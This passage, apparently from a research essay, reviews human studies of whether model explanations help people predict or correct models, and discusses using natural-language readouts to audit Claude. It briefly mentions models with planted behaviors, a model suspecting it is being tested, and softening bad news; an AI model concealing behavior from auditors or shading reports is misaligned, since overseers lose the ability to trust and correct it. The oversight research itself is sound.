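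| What participants mentioned | No explanation | Real saliency maps | Oracle maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model responds to cars or other vehicles | 17% | 13% | 42% |
| Blurring doesn't change an answer of "no train or bus" | 83% | 13% | 33% |

The oracle seems to have drawn attention to the cars and away from a simple pattern in the answers. The groups were tiny (the 83% is about five people out of six), so the exact figures are unreliable. But a distraction like this would matter in an audit, because a description that focuses on one suspicion could lead an auditor to overlook a pattern she would have found in the transcripts on her own.

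### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that people can understand a model without getting better at judging it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

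The model used either two or eight facts about an apartment, and participants either saw the formula or didn't. In the simplest version, they could see that the model added a fixed amount for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. For nearly all the apartments, the predictions were the same in every version, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

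People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But for ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' estimates.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted far too high a price because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who saw the model's formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see it. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States had the same result.

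The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much information that they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out unusual apartments, and people who saw the formula did essentially no worse than those who didn't.

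This is a difficulty for the view that an overseer must understand the encoding. These participants could read the model's entire rule and had learned to use it, but understanding it didn't improve their final judgments. A supporter of that view could reply that understanding is necessary but not sufficient, or that people with more time and training would have used the formula better. The participants were members of the public, and those in the first two experiments were paid only $2.50 each. Still, the remedies that worked were simple, and an auditor could use one of them at no expense by writing down her own judgment of a transcript before looking at any readout.

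People can also get better at changing a model's answers without getting better at predicting them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 participants guessed whether one of several models would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. Some participants practiced with highlights on the words that supposedly mattered most to the classification, then did the same task on new reviews without highlights.

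The table shows the results for a version of BERT. LIME and integrated gradients are two standard ways to calculate which words matter. The other highlights came from a much simpler model trained to imitate BERT's verdicts.

| Help during practice | Guessed BERT's verdict | Reversed it by editing, with help | Reversed it by editing, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 15% | 12% |
| LIME highlights | 56% | 14% | 8% |
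| Integrated gradients highlights | 57% | 24% | 14% |
| Highlights from the simple model | 61% | 32% | 21% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 telltale words | 56% | 41% | 32% |

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the model's verdict, but the list of telltale words more than doubled their success at reversing it, even after they could no longer see the list. Arora and colleagues suggest that someone may learn a few words that push the model toward one verdict without learning how it combines all the words in a review. An overseer with this kind of partial knowledge might be able to find a prompt that makes a model misbehave, but not to predict its behavior in general.

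The integrated gradients highlights helped only while people could see them. This matters less for an auditor, who would normally keep her readout. The LIME highlights didn't help at all, although people paid attention to them. The first word that participants with LIME replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words 67% of the time. An overseer can therefore base her actions heavily on a readout without learning anything useful from it.

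The most useful help in this experiment came from a simple model that learned only from BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews. The grid of animal pictures and the best tools in AuditBench also used only a model's outputs. An experiment that compares a readout with no help may therefore overstate the readout's value, because an overseer could have spent the same effort studying the model's outputs.

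### Knowing about a problem and acting on it

Even an accurate description may not change a decision. In pilot studies for the experiment with invented animals, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers dropped the question about fitness for use and asked only which attributes were relevant. The data scientists who doubted their model but were still willing to deploy it seem to have behaved similarly.

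Neither result proves that people decided badly. A biased classifier can still be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person playing with invented animals has nothing to lose by approving a biased classifier. To test decisions, researchers need to attach a loss to each mistake, as in the earlier example of the company's release decision. They could then tell whether someone ignored a readout or correctly judged that it wasn't worth acting on.

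### Four tests with people

Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for measuring whether an explanation of a model's internals helps people:

1. **Prediction:** people see an explanation and predict the model's behavior on new inputs.
2. **Identification:** people see a mistake and try to find its cause, with and without the explanation.
3. **Intervention:** people propose a fix on the basis of the explanation, and researchers check whether it works.
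4. **Agreement:** several people interpret the same thing, such as the texts that activate a feature, and researchers measure how well their interpretations match.

The prediction and intervention tasks each measure uplift. For the identification task, the researchers would also record how long people take, because a readout that only saved an auditor time could still be valuable.

Agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose two auditors read 100 NLA descriptions and decide whether each one refers to a test. They agree on 90, which sounds impressive. But if each of them answers "no" 90% of the time, they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Barez and colleagues suggest, is

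κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A readout could pass one of these tests and fail another. The apartment formula would do well on prediction, while the list of telltale words would do well on something close to intervention but fail prediction. The oracle maps would probably fail the agreement test even though they contained the right answer. Two auditors might agree completely on what it means that a model is "deciding to soften bad news" when the sentence is false. Agreement only shows that people understand the words the same way, so it needs to accompany one of the other tests.

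None of the four tasks tests whether people make better decisions about releasing or restricting a model with readouts. Intervention comes closest, but in that task people repair a known mistake rather than decide whether a model that seems well behaved is safe. Researchers could test release decisions by giving auditors a mix of ordinary models and models with planted behaviors, then scoring the auditors' decisions by the resulting losses.

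Barez and colleagues warn that studies with people are expensive and that participants' expertise can distort the results. An explanation that interpretability researchers find clear may mean nothing to a specialist in medicine or cybersecurity, and the reverse can also happen. A company should therefore test a readout on the kind of people who will use it, such as board members, rather than on PhD students who study interpretability.

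### From simple classifiers to language models

The older experiments used models that give a price or choose between two answers, and the explanations were formulas, charts and highlights. We can't use their exact results to estimate how much an NLA would help someone who audits Claude. In the apartment experiment, the formula and the facts about each apartment fully determined the prediction, so there was nothing hidden to find. A readout from a language model might reveal information that appears nowhere else, such as the model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, and so could be more valuable than any of these explanations.

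English descriptions also remove one of the obstacles, since anyone can read a sentence about rabbits, while hardly any of the data scientists could say what a score on a chart meant. But the data scientist who decided that the jump at age 38 "makes sense" had no trouble reading the chart. He accepted what it showed without asking whether something had gone wrong, and fluent prose may encourage that mistake more than a chart does.

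Overload is likely to be worse with an NLA. A formula with eight terms seems to have been too much for some people, and an NLA can write up to about 500 tokens about every token in a conversation. A 1,000-token reply could therefore have as many as 500,000 tokens of description, which would take a person roughly 25 hours to read. Somebody or something has to select the passages the reader sees, and a poor selection could hide the important ones or make a rare suspicion look typical.

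An AI agent could read an entire readout, which is one reason results from automated investigators may not apply to people. In Frey and Ethayarajh's work, product listings became more informative to a language model but not much more informative to people. An agent's success shows that the readout contains useful information, but a person may lack the patience or background to find it.

An agent's failure is also hard to interpret. Agents in AuditBench neglected useful tools and followed misleading ones, and the participants who missed the pattern in the blurred pictures may have had a similar problem. But an agent begins each game with no memory of the last, while a human auditor could use the same tool for months and learn which of its outputs to distrust. Most of the human experiments lasted no more than two hours, so their participants didn't have that chance either.
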